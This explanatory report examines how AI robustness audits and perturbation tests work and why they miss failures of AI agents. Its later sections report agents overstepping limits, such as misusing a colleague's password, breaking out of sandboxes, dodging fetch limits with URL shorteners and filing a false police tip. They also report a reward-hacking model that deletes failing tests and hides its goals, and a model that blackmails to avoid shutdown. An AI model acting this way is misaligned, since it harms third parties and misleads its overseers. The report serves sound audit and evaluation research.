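In its companion guide on robustness, AESIA (2025) gives the example of a system that classifies police reports as true or false. The worst mistake is to label a true report as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. The provider wants to know whether a few keywords can change the result. It takes equal numbers of true and false reports from its test data, assembles a broad list of Spanish words, and creates new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of the words. It then compares the system's classifications of the new versions and the originals.

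This is a perturbation test in the sense of the previous section, with 5% of the words in place of ε, and it has the usual weaknesses. The changes are random, and random changes to images did far less damage than changes chosen by an attack, so a good result is weak evidence that the system would withstand a person who words a report to deceive it. Changing ten random words can also change a report's meaning, in which case the system might be right to change its answer. AESIA gives no pass mark, so the provider has to decide how much change in the answers is too much.

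The design uses equal numbers of true and false reports, which makes a useless system easier to spot. If only 50 of 1,000 reports were false, a system that labelled every report true would be 95% accurate both before and after the words changed, so it would seem perfectly robust. With equal numbers, its accuracy would be 50% both times. Nolte and colleagues raise the general problem that a model may look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another, and the Act leaves the choice of measure to the provider. They suggest that researchers study "robustness hacking", by analogy with picking whichever fairness metric gives the best result.

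In the annex to its robustness guide, AESIA recommends perturbation tests to evaluate how a system will behave in real use, where inputs are less controlled. For images, it mentions droplets on the lens, vibration, rotation, brightness, air turbulence, noise, blur and overexposure. For sound, it suggests disturbances at frequencies audible or inaudible to people. Elsewhere it recommends TextAttack, a library of attacks on language-processing models. It warns that results from tests around particular examples hold only for those examples. A classifier that still recognises one car after a five-degree rotation may not recognise another car rotated by the same amount.

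The third group of examples in the annex does concern agents, specifically those that learn by reinforcement, or trial and error with rewards. A tester can apply disturbing forces to such an agent, influence it to take the worst possible action, or place an adversary in its environment. Most of these methods seem to come from work on training more robust agents, and AESIA describes them partly in those terms. They show that a perturbation test can cover many steps instead of a single answer, as when someone pushes a simulated robot to see whether it stays upright. But in these examples the disturbance still comes from a tester or an adversary, and the agent's goal is taken as given.

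### Reachability

The robustness guide also defines reachability, a property that suits agents much better. It is one of five desirable properties the guide lists. The others are reliability (consistency between estimates), stability and sensitivity (both about how far the output may change when the input does), and relevance (how much each input influences the output). Reachability is accuracy over many steps, and AESIA applies it to systems that perceive the state of their environment, act, observe the effect and act again. It concerns whether the system's decisions can bring about certain defined states, which may be goals to achieve or failures to avoid.

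In AESIA's example of sensitivity, an insulin pump must keep the amount it delivers within the manufacturer's recommended doses. A tester could check this by varying the blood-sugar reading slightly and looking at the next dose. But each dose changes the patient's blood sugar and therefore the next reading, so several doses in a row could each be within the limit and together bring the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. A reachability test would instead define dangerously low blood sugar as a failure state and check whether any realistic sequence of readings and doses leads to it.

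The same approach would work for the password incident, at least in outline. The failure state would be "the agent is logged in to a machine outside the exercise". A tester could add a decoy machine, run the exercise 200 times without altering any input, and count the runs that end there. The tester would have to think of this failure state in advance. They also couldn't tell from the count whether the agent knew the machine was off limits, which matters if the auditor is interested in deception.

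AESIA gives no such test. The annex groups its metrics by kind of prediction (sorting into two categories, sorting into several, scoring and so on), and none of them counts the states an agent reaches. For systems that learn by reinforcement, AESIA recommends testing both in simulation and in the real world with metrics adapted to the task, but it doesn't supply those metrics. In its other worked example, which scores employees for promotion, the provider chooses to test reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance. The provider leaves out reachability, which is reasonable because the system doesn't take any actions. Later the guide calls reachability "achievability", probably because of a translation error, and refers readers to an international standard.

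AESIA probably knew about the problem. Its chapter on resistance to errors cites work by Lukas Gloor and Kaj Sotala on superintelligence and suffering, discusses how hard it may be to control the values of an artificial agent, and recommends designing systems to fail in harmless ways and identifying how to shut them down. In the worked example that follows, which is about missing data, a promotion system flags incomplete employee records for staff to correct and produces an alternative ranking with estimated values. AESIA had named a risk from agents and defined a property that a test could check, but its guide doesn't include the test.

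### AI Verify's boundary attack on loan data

Singapore's toolkit is an example of a tool carried over from one kind of data to another. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists the toolkit's technical tests for traditional AI, which cover fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify has separate tools for generative AI. The user supplies test data and a model saved as a file, and the toolkit runs black-box tests on the model. It accepts image models and tabular models, which take rows of data such as loan applications.

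AI Verify's robustness tests for images come from the Image Corruption Toolbox. They include blur, weather effects, three kinds of noise, compression, a random tilt, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Each of the nineteen corruptions has five severity levels, so a full run produces 95 altered versions of every test image. These changes could plausibly happen to a photograph, and someone auditing a camera system could learn a lot from them.

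For tabular data, the toolkit uses the boundary attack. On its Robustness Toolbox page, AI Verify explains that this algorithm is meant for images and advises caution in interpreting results on tables because such use is "not well-tested". AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Tests* page doesn't repeat this warning, though its sample command runs the attack on a logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum, with tabular credit data. AI Verify's *aiverify-robustness-toolbox* page, where users can download the test, also demonstrates it on credit data.

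The attack is hard to apply to tables because their columns have meanings. It starts with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The nearest equivalent in a loan application is to set random entries to their highest or lowest values. The attack then moves the application back towards the original while keeping the decision wrong. This can produce an applicant who has more open loans than she has ever taken out, or who has worked longer than she has been alive. No real customer could submit these applications, so a model that gets them wrong may still be sound in practice. If the altered application does describe a possible person, a different decision may be right, as with the applicant whose income crosses the lender's threshold.

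The toolkit's output adds to the problem because it leaves out the size of the changes. The output lists accuracy on the original data, accuracy on the altered data, the number of altered samples, and the number of samples for which the attack failed. The boundary attack keeps only changes that leave the answer wrong, so accuracy on the successfully altered samples should be close to zero for almost any model. A sturdy model differs from a fragile one in how far the attack had to move each sample, so an auditor who reads only the bar chart of the two accuracies can't tell them apart.

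An agent would be even harder to test with this toolkit. A saved file contains a model, but an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions, which are usually not in the file. Even if the toolkit could load the model, it would not be testing the system that the company deploys.

### Standards, published and in draft

AESIA's robustness guide relies heavily on ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing neural network robustness. The first part, a 2021 technical report, is an overview that includes statistical and empirical methods. The second part, published in 2023, covers formal verification methods. According to AESIA, these methods can address stability, sensitivity, relevance or reachability, so the published standards give auditors a way to test an agent over many steps.

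This approach works for few systems, because a proof about reachability needs an exact description of how the environment responds to each action. Engineers can often write at least an approximate description for an insulin pump or a robot arm, but nobody has one for an agent that can visit any website and log in to any server. Formal methods are also hard to apply to much simpler systems, and AESIA notes that they may be unusable for large tables of mixed data.

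International standards also lack the legal effect of European ones. Nolte and colleagues explain that once the European Commission accepts a technical standard as "harmonised", authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by 30 April 2025. In December 2025, AESIA described the draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still under development, but expected it to become the foundational standard for assessing both. A separate draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity. Problems with the standards then helped to delay the high-risk duties.

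The delay may partly explain why research libraries appear in official guidance. AESIA's cybersecurity guide had no harmonised standard to cite, so it refers to ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security in general, and ISO/IEC 27017, which covers cloud services. Neither contains a test for AI models. ART and Foolbox were free, familiar and ready to use. AESIA has promised to update its guides as the European standards develop, so the guides could change quickly if the final standards specify other tests. If the standards specify the same tests, those tests could go from being examples in a non-binding guide to being the ordinary way to show compliance.

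| Document or toolkit | Tool or test named | System assumed | Any test of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No test; names poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws | Any high-risk system | None |
| AESIA, cybersecurity guide | ART, Foolbox and MLSecTools; simulated attacks during audits | Decisions on public aid; recognition of employees on camera | None; recommends OWASP's list for language models as a source of information |
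| AESIA, robustness guide | Random changes to 5% of words; image and sound disturbances; formal methods | Classifier of police reports; promotion scores | Disturbances for agents that learn by reinforcement; defines reachability but gives no test |
| AI Verify, Robustness Toolbox | Boundary attack | Image and tabular models | None |
| AI Verify, Image Corruption Toolbox | Nineteen corruptions at five severity levels | Image models | None |
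| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Neural networks | Can address reachability, according to AESIA |

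## What do auditors use and measure in practice?

Interviews, surveys and published audit reports are better evidence of what auditors do than official guides, because auditors may not follow a guide's recommendations. Most of this evidence suggests that auditors use fairness metrics and checklists. Perturbation tests appear in it less often.

### The tools on offer

*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems and on an inventory of 435 audit tools. The inventory sorts the tools by the stage of an audit at which they help.

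| Stage of the audit | What the tools help auditors do | Examples | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to examine and harms to look for | AI Incident Database | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choose principles and criteria | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine a company's data or model through a controlled channel | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 13 |
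| Data collection | Gather evidence of how a system treats people | Selenium, YouTube Regrets | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360, Foolbox | 126 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | Google's Facets | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise a response to the harms | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 14 |

Standards and performance analysis account for 320 of the 435 tools, or 74%. Most of the standards tools are documents, such as statements of principles, self-assessment checklists and templates for describing a model, and few contain code or data. They can help an auditor decide what to look for, but the auditor needs other tools to check for it.

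Perturbation tools such as Foolbox fall under performance analysis, along with benchmarks, monitoring software, fairness metrics, explainability tools and A/B tests. A/B tests compare two versions of a system on real users. Perturbation tools can therefore be only a fraction of the 126 tools, and a smaller fraction of the full set.

For audits of agents, the shortage of tools for discovering harms may matter more than anything in the performance group. An auditor who has never imagined an agent logging in to the wrong company's server won't look for a test of it. Several of the 43 harms-discovery tools are incident databases, which mostly record harms after they happen and often rely on second-hand reports. Even so, an auditor who read about the January password incident in one could add a decoy server to the next test.

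The inventory counts each tool once, however many auditors use it, and leaves out software that consultancies wrote for themselves and never advertised. It therefore shows what an auditor could find with a thorough search, which may differ considerably from what auditors use.

Counting measures instead of tools gives a similar result. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 800 measures from computing research and matched them to 11 ethical principles. Most concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Most also assessed a model or its outputs, and few accounted for interactions between the parts of a system, such as the one that led to the password incident.

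Developers are still adding fairness tools. On 4 November 2026, AI Bias Auditing Tool, a program designed for beginners, joined the OECD's public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The user uploads a table of decisions, then picks a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and the column that holds the outcome. The program works out each group's approval rate and uses Fairlearn to calculate the gap between the highest and the lowest. If a bank approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the gap is 0.10. The program then draws charts and writes a short audit report.

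The same catalogue lists a tool with dedicated procedures for controlling agents and for multi-agent systems, so auditors looking for help with agents can find some. But a beginner who searches for "audit" may well first find the bias program, which produces a finished report within minutes.

### What auditors told the interviewers

The 35 practitioners had plenty of frameworks to choose from, but many still didn't know what to measure. One auditor from a civil society group said that even when a law supplies a benchmark, the metrics remain unclear. This auditor was nervous about the spread of the word "audit" into policy and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Another practitioner said that many companies don't know where to start, so a tool with a built-in framework helps, even though a template isn't the right answer. A toolkit could plausibly set the scope of an audit this way, because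 a company that doesn't know what to ask will probably begin with the questions in the software.

Some interviewees complained that those questions focused too narrowly on fairness. One wanted "tools that describe the non-fairness components of an audit". Another looked for criteria on explainability, privacy and transparency, and had to assemble a set from separate open-source tools, which takes enough expertise to know what is missing. Neither complaint was about too much testing with altered images.

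Interviewees also described a gap between legal and compliance staff on one side and engineers on the other. An employee of a large technology company suggested that regulators write guidance in three tiers: a non-technical legal minimum, more precise and feasible ways to comply, and ideal practices for those who can do more. Article 15 of the EU AI Act resembles the bottom tier, and AESIA tries to supply the middle one with its guides.

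Access came up more often than almost any other topic. Large companies provided most of the tools that let outsiders examine a model or its data through a controlled channel, and these companies decide what to show. One interviewee said that Reddit and Twitter had begun to charge for automated access to their data, which hurt auditors as well as the AI companies that were copying it. Another said that access usually goes to people willing to praise the technology. Some companies also ask auditors to explain their plans in advance, which gives the companies time to prepare.

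Auditors without access to a company's systems collect evidence from outside. Selenium, one of the most popular tools in the inventory, is general-purpose software that controls a web browser automatically, and developers use it to test websites. An auditor can use it to visit a website as several invented users, such as a man and a woman with the same work history, and record which job advertisements each one sees. Researchers call this a sock puppet audit. The programs that collect the data break whenever the website changes, and one interviewee called them "a pain". A journalist still preferred this approach because auditors who are given access by a company see only what it chooses to show them.

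This kind of evidence is in some ways closer to what an audit of an agent needs, because it records what a system did over a series of steps and doesn't require anyone to supply a correct label. But an outsider with a browser can see only what reaches the browser. They can see on the order page that a shopping agent ordered the wrong item, but not that a company's internal agent read a file it had no permission to read, because that evidence is in the company's logs.

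Another limit is that evaluation tools often work in only one language and don't account for the setting in which people use the system, according to *Technical AI Governance in Practice*. The tests built for its case study covered six languages, and language models' performance varied considerably from one language to another. A company could run a well-designed English test on a customer-service model, get a good score, and learn little about the service its Portuguese-speaking customers receive.

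### Fairness tools as the default

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who work on audits. Of these, 62% said they used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, while only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. AI Fairness 360 is an open-source package that calculates fairness metrics and offers ways to reduce bias. IBM released it in 2018, the same year as ART.

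So most of these practitioners assembled their own audits from existing components. A toolkit could therefore influence the result considerably, since an auditor without a framework has no list of risks to compare with what the software covers. The auditor's own judgement could also influence the result, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

The figures weaken the idea that perturbation tests in particular kept agents' failures out of audits. If a ready-made tool limited what a typical audit covered in 2022, it was more likely a fairness package than Foolbox or ART. The 62% covers existing tools of any kind, so some of these respondents may also have used ART. The survey also predates the wide deployment of agents, so it can't be taken as a description of auditors in 2026.

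A broader version of the idea still holds, because fairness metrics and perturbation tests both suit systems that take a case and return a decision. An auditor could force an agent's record into that form, for example by marking each session as a success or a failure. Comparing the results by users' sex would then show whether the agent serves men and women equally well, but it could miss an unauthorised login during a session marked as a success.

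### A hiring rule outside hiring

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies, ranging from questionnaires to software. It found that some of these tools feature measurement methods in settings that don't suit them. Kaye and Dixon call this "off-label" use, a term for prescribing a drug for a condition that regulators haven't approved it to treat. They warn that a poor tool can create a false sense of confidence, and they consider scores especially risky because a score looks simple to interpret even when the documentation doesn't explain how to read it.

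One example is the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employment decisions. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. Investigators use the rule as a rough screen to decide where to look more closely. The employer can then argue that the selection procedure is relevant to the job.

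Suppose a welfare office in another country applies the rule to software that picks claims for fraud investigation. The software flags 2% of claims from citizens and 4% of claims from immigrants. If the auditor treats not being flagged as the favourable outcome, the rates are 98% and 96%, and the software easily passes with a ratio of 0.98. If the auditor compares the rates of being flagged, the same data give a ratio of 0.5, which looks like a serious disparity. This choice seldom comes up in hiring, because the rule compares selection rates. In fraud detection, the choice determines the result, and the 80% threshold has no legal standing there.

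Auditing tools need to suit the country as well as the task. In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Andrews reported on the review for an association of privacy professionals and highlighted its finding that organisations don't always take the time to adopt guidelines suited to their country's regulations or their own use of the technology. A threshold from American employment law can easily spread to other countries this way, because the code is free and includes the 0.8 figure.

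AI Verify's use of an image attack on loan applications, against the advice in its own documentation, is off-label in the same sense. In both cases the software runs without errors and returns a figure, and the output doesn't show that the method was developed for a different use.

This also limits what anyone can infer from an auditor's use of a tool. An auditor might run ART on a language model that acts as an agent and report that the model withstood the attacks. The report would be accurate about the attacks, but a hurried reader could mistake it for evidence about how the agent behaves.

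### New York's audit of one ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what auditors must measure. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city have had to get an independent bias audit no more than a year before using the tool, and publish a summary of the results. The core of the audit is the impact ratio, the same comparison used in the four-fifths rule.

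For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates it as follows.

1. Count the candidates in each group and the number that the tool selected.
2. Divide the second number by the first to get the group's selection rate.
3. Divide each group's rate by the highest rate of any group.

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 22.5 / 30, or 0.75, for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

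Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and compares the share of each group that scored above it. Suppose 540 of the 1,000 men and 360 of the 800 women did. Their rates are 54% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.83. But the employer may interview only the top 180 candidates. If 140 of those are men and 40 are women, the rates are 14% and 5%, and the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is 0.36. The published figure of 0.83 would be correct under the city's method, but readers could not tell from it that the ratio for interviews was much lower.

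The ratio also doesn't measure how well the tool works. Software that picked candidates at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group. So would a tool that any candidate could fool by pasting the job description into a CV in white text, if men and women did this equally often. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) describe assessing and reporting a system's performance and impact as one of the most concrete steps towards accountability. The New York audit leaves out performance and covers only one kind of impact. The law doesn't require it to cover age or disability, for example.

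A recruitment agent could pass just as easily while reading candidates' private messages or telling rejected candidates that the employer had withdrawn the job. If it did this to every group at the same rate, the ratio wouldn't change.

Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit under the law that they could find as of early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software in hiring.

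The difference isn't a count of violations, because some of the software falls outside the law's definition, some of the companies may not use it for jobs in New York, and the researchers may have missed some posted reports. It does mean that the public record covers a small and probably unrepresentative group of employers. Gerchick and colleagues also note that the audits' critics include some of the auditors who conducted them, who have argued that the audits aren't holistic evaluations of hiring tools.

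These audits don't fit well with the theory that auditors' tools determine what they measure. The city's rules define the ratio, so an auditor with much better software would still report the same one. The calculation needs only a spreadsheet and a few divisions, though a free tool such as Fairlearn makes it quicker.

### Forty-four requirements for a robustness audit

The law has been less precise about robustness. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what any framework for auditing robustness should cover. They derived 43 requirements, in 16 categories, from 74 of the 2,890 records their literature search found. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners also made 586 substantive comments, which led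 to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains.

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish tests from audits more carefully than most of the official guides do. A test produces an observation, such as a classifier's accuracy on noisy images, while an audit judges whether the evidence is sufficient to support a specific claim. The claim must identify the system, the acceptable behaviour and the conditions under which the system must maintain it. For example, "This classifier is robust" is too vague to audit, but "This classifier stays above 90% accuracy when the images contain Gaussian noise at severity 3" is specific enough. Evidence for the second claim doesn't support a claim about accuracy in fog.

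Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe outside-the-box access, which lets an auditor see the code, documentation, data and internal test results from a system's development and deployment. It also includes logs, so it would cover the transcripts that revealed the password incident.

In principle, an auditor could apply this approach to an agent, for example by examining the claim that it uses only the accounts on a given list even if someone connects its simulation to the internet by mistake. Owotogbe and colleagues include changes in operating conditions and external dependencies, and they point out that failures can arise from interactions between components, so testing the model alone may not be enough.

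Their vocabulary nevertheless comes from the older field. They define 20 key concepts, and agents, goals and deception aren't among them. Their definition of a threat model covers what an attacker can know and do. They define robustness as the ability to maintain acceptable behaviour when inputs or conditions change. This definition wouldn't help an auditor detect an agent that misleads its user when nothing has changed and no attacker is present, unless the auditor had thought to include honesty in the description of acceptable behaviour.

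The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the practitioners were rating requirements that the researchers had already drawn from the literature. It is easy to agree that an audit should define its scope, and agreeing doesn't show that practitioners do this in their own work. The single new requirement could mean that the list was nearly complete, or that people answering a questionnaire about robustness didn't mention other concerns, such as deceptive agents. Nobody has yet tested in real audits whether the requirements help.

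### What the public record can't settle

None of these studies gives the share of compliance audits that include a perturbation test. The inventory counts tools, the 2022 survey's questions covered existing tools as a group, and the interviews with 35 people can reveal problems but can't support percentages. Download figures for ART don't help much either, since they don't separate auditors from students, researchers and automated systems.

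The New York reports are informative because the law requires publication and prescribes the measure. Elsewhere, a reader often can't tell from a developer's system card or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate which tests an auditor ran. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended that the law require disclosure of key parts of audit findings so that other experts can review them. Without such disclosure, an outsider can't tell whether an auditor tested for unauthorised actions and found none or never tested for them.

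Showing that a toolkit caused an omission is just as hard. A researcher would want to compare audits of similar systems, knowing the criteria, budget and access for each, to see whether auditors who relied on ready-made software missed more than those who built their own tests. The New York audits can't be used for this comparison because every auditor had to calculate the same ratio.

Europe will produce many more assessments once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. The OECD's catalogue already includes a dataset from an independent project that links each obligation in the Act to the evidence an auditor would expect, along with deadlines and warning signs. For now, the dataset is a forecast of what auditors will want. The Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation available for the authorities, but it doesn't require them to publish it, so researchers may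 still be unable to see the test results of most high-risk systems.

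## Which failures of AI agents does a perturbation test miss?

A perturbation test can miss an agent's unauthorised actions, its deception of users or overseers, and its steady pursuit of a goal nobody wanted. The test measures whether behaviour changes when the input changes, but an agent can behave badly in the same way every time. Part of the method still works on agents, mostly where an outside attacker causes the harm.

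### Stability is not alignment

Suppose an auditor gives an office agent 200 requests, such as "Send the March sales figures to the finance team". In 194 of them, the agent uses only its own account. In the other 6, it can't open a file, finds a colleague's password in an old email and logs in as that colleague. The auditor then rewords every request in ten ways, and each time the agent acts as it did with the original wording.

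A stability test is a perturbation test that compares an agent's behaviour before and after the change. Here it counts the reworded runs that match the original. All 200 × 10 = 2,000 reworded runs match, so the agent scores 2,000 out of 2,000, even though it misuses a password in 6 × 10 = 60 of them, or 3%. The test has worked properly, but it measures consistency, so it misses misaligned behaviour that is the same in the original and reworded runs.

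An agent that misuses the password less often could get a lower stability score. Suppose another agent misuses the password in the same six original requests, but in only half of their reworded versions. Misuse then occurs in 30 reworded runs instead of 60, yet the stability score falls to 1,970.

The score does limit how much rewording can change the rate of misuse. Let m₀ be the share of original runs that contain misuse, m the share of reworded runs that do, and s the stability score as a fraction. Each reworded run that differs from its original can add or remove at most one case of misuse, so m can't differ from m₀ by more than 1 − s. For the second agent, m₀ is 3%, m is 1.5% and 1 − s is 1.5%, so the shift is as large as the limit allows. A perfect score means that rewording doesn't change the rate of misuse, whether that rate is 0%, 3% or 100%.

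Robust accuracy compares answers with correct labels, so it measures more than consistency, but it catches this failure only if the labels cover the agent's actions. If a run counts as right only when the agent stays in its own account, the agent scores 1,940 out of 2,000 and the auditor sees the problem. If a run counts as right whenever the finance team receives the correct figures, the score returns to 2,000. The rule about accounts is therefore what exposes the failure, and the auditor could have found the same 3% by applying it to the original 200 runs.

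Rewording is also a poor way to find rare misuse. Suppose 3% of requests lead the agent to misuse a password, however the user words them. An auditor who picks 20 requests at random and rewords each one 100 ways gets 2,000 runs, but has a 54% chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of picking no request that leads to misuse. With 200 different requests and no rewording, the chance is about 0.2%.

### Unauthorised action during a task

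Perturbation tests assume that each input produces one output, and an unauthorised action usually happens between the two. In the sales example, the output is an email with the right figures attached, which looks the same whether the agent opened the file with its own account or a colleague's. An auditor who read only the emails would pass all 200 runs.

It is also risky to assume that a small edit preserves an instruction's meaning, because one word can change what the agent is permitted to do. If "use the test account" becomes "use the main account", the agent should behave differently, but a stability test would count the difference against it.

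Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions describes real cases of this kind. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and that one of the databases the models accessed belonged to a state agency that charges for queries.

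The best-documented case is a false tip to the police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam.

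The model's instructions forbade it to log in, open an account, buy anything, give personal data or send anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". An auditor who checked the run against each item on that list might well have passed it.

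A perturbation test would probably have missed this failure, because the model might have sent a similar tip each time the tester changed the street name or reworded the page. The tester also had no correct answer to compare the result with, since the model had made up its own task.

Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This sort of failure would probably survive rewording, since a database that charges a fee charges the same amount however the user phrases the question.

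Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing transcripts. It began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, in which internet access was supposed to be off, and later added tests that gave Claude internet access on purpose. Rijo points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed, or the share of runs in which the behaviours appeared. The report is therefore good evidence that such actions happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

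Anthropic ran a more controlled test to measure rates. It put its models in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened with gaps a model could exploit. It then counted the scenarios in which the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covered the results for Anthropic's newest cybersecurity model and two others.

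| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos 5.2 is almost the same as for the imaginary office agent. The bottom two models differ by two cases per 1,000 scenarios, which is too few to matter much, but the drop from 39% is large. A stability score might not have shown that drop, because both versions of Mythos would score 100% if each version acted the same way under every rewording.

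The lower figure may make the newer model look better than it is, because that model more often said it suspected it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. The figure is relevant to both Mythos and Fable, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, the version open to all users, as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

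### Deception of users and overseers

Perturbation tests rely on a known right answer, but when an agent reports on its own work, the auditor often has nothing to check the report against.

Suppose a programming agent deletes three failing tests and tells the user that all tests passed. The auditor words the same request ten ways and gets "All tests passed" every time. An honest agent might report three failures on one attempt and two on the next, because it fixed one of them, and the perturbation test would rate it lower for being less consistent.

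During a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. Each submission might have looked ordinary to the person who received it. The deception was about who sent it, and comparing outputs under different wordings wouldn't reveal that.

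Researchers have also measured deception in a model they trained for research. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave an experimental model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a test report success without solving the problem. It also began to do things nobody had trained it to do, including hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools.

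The researchers measured the hiding by comparing the model's written reasoning with what it then told the user. When asked about its goals, the model could reason that its real goal was to maximise reward and then give a reassuring answer about being helpful. IBTimes UK reports that the model hid dangerous intent 70% of the time. In another test, the researchers asked the model to help build a tool for detecting cheating, and it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs.

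These rates come from a model that the researchers had deliberately exposed to cheating, so they aren't estimates for products on sale. The method matters more to auditors than the rates, because a tester who saw only the answers would have found the same reassuring statement under many wordings. The contradiction was visible only in the reasoning. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. An auditor could have reworded the chat prompts thousands of times without finding this misalignment.

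Auditors can't always rely on a model's written reasoning, since the model may leave things out. Records of what the agent did are harder to dispute. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human who was standing in for someone else. The first three leave traces that an auditor can compare with the agent's account, if the agent can't edit the only copy of those traces.

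### Consistent pursuit of an unwanted goal

Perturbation tests are based on the assumption that harm comes from outside the agent, but an agent with an unwanted goal can cause harm without an attacker. Its inputs may be clean, and nothing the tester could perturb would make the problem appear or go away.

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The model learned from internal emails that the company planned to shut it down and that an executive was having an affair. In one run, it threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other insider misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios. The behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

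An agent that blackmails at random in 96% of runs would do very well on a stability test. The chance that two of its runs match is 0.96² + 0.04², or about 92%. An agent that blackmails in only 4% of runs would get the same score, so an auditor couldn't tell the two apart from the score alone.

Anthropic ran something close to a perturbation test on a real incident, and the result shows why the scoring matters. In July it disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises, in the same series as the January password incident. The models had to "find the flag", hidden text that proves a successful break-in. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm.

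A stability test would have counted this as a match, even though the edit had changed what the model ought to do and its behaviour should have changed too. An auditor can test for this failure by deliberately changing one fact, such as who owns a server, so that the agent ought to stop, and requiring its behaviour to change.

It is debatable whether the incident shows an unwanted goal. Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow. The models were only trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and didn't conceal evidence. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. A person who breaks into the wrong building because of bad instructions has made a different kind of mistake from one who wanted to burgle it, though the difference may not matter much to the building's owner.

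A more general objection is that agents may not pursue goals consistently enough for this argument to apply to most of their failures. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 paper featured on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, asks whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. It divides errors into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, a different mistake each time.

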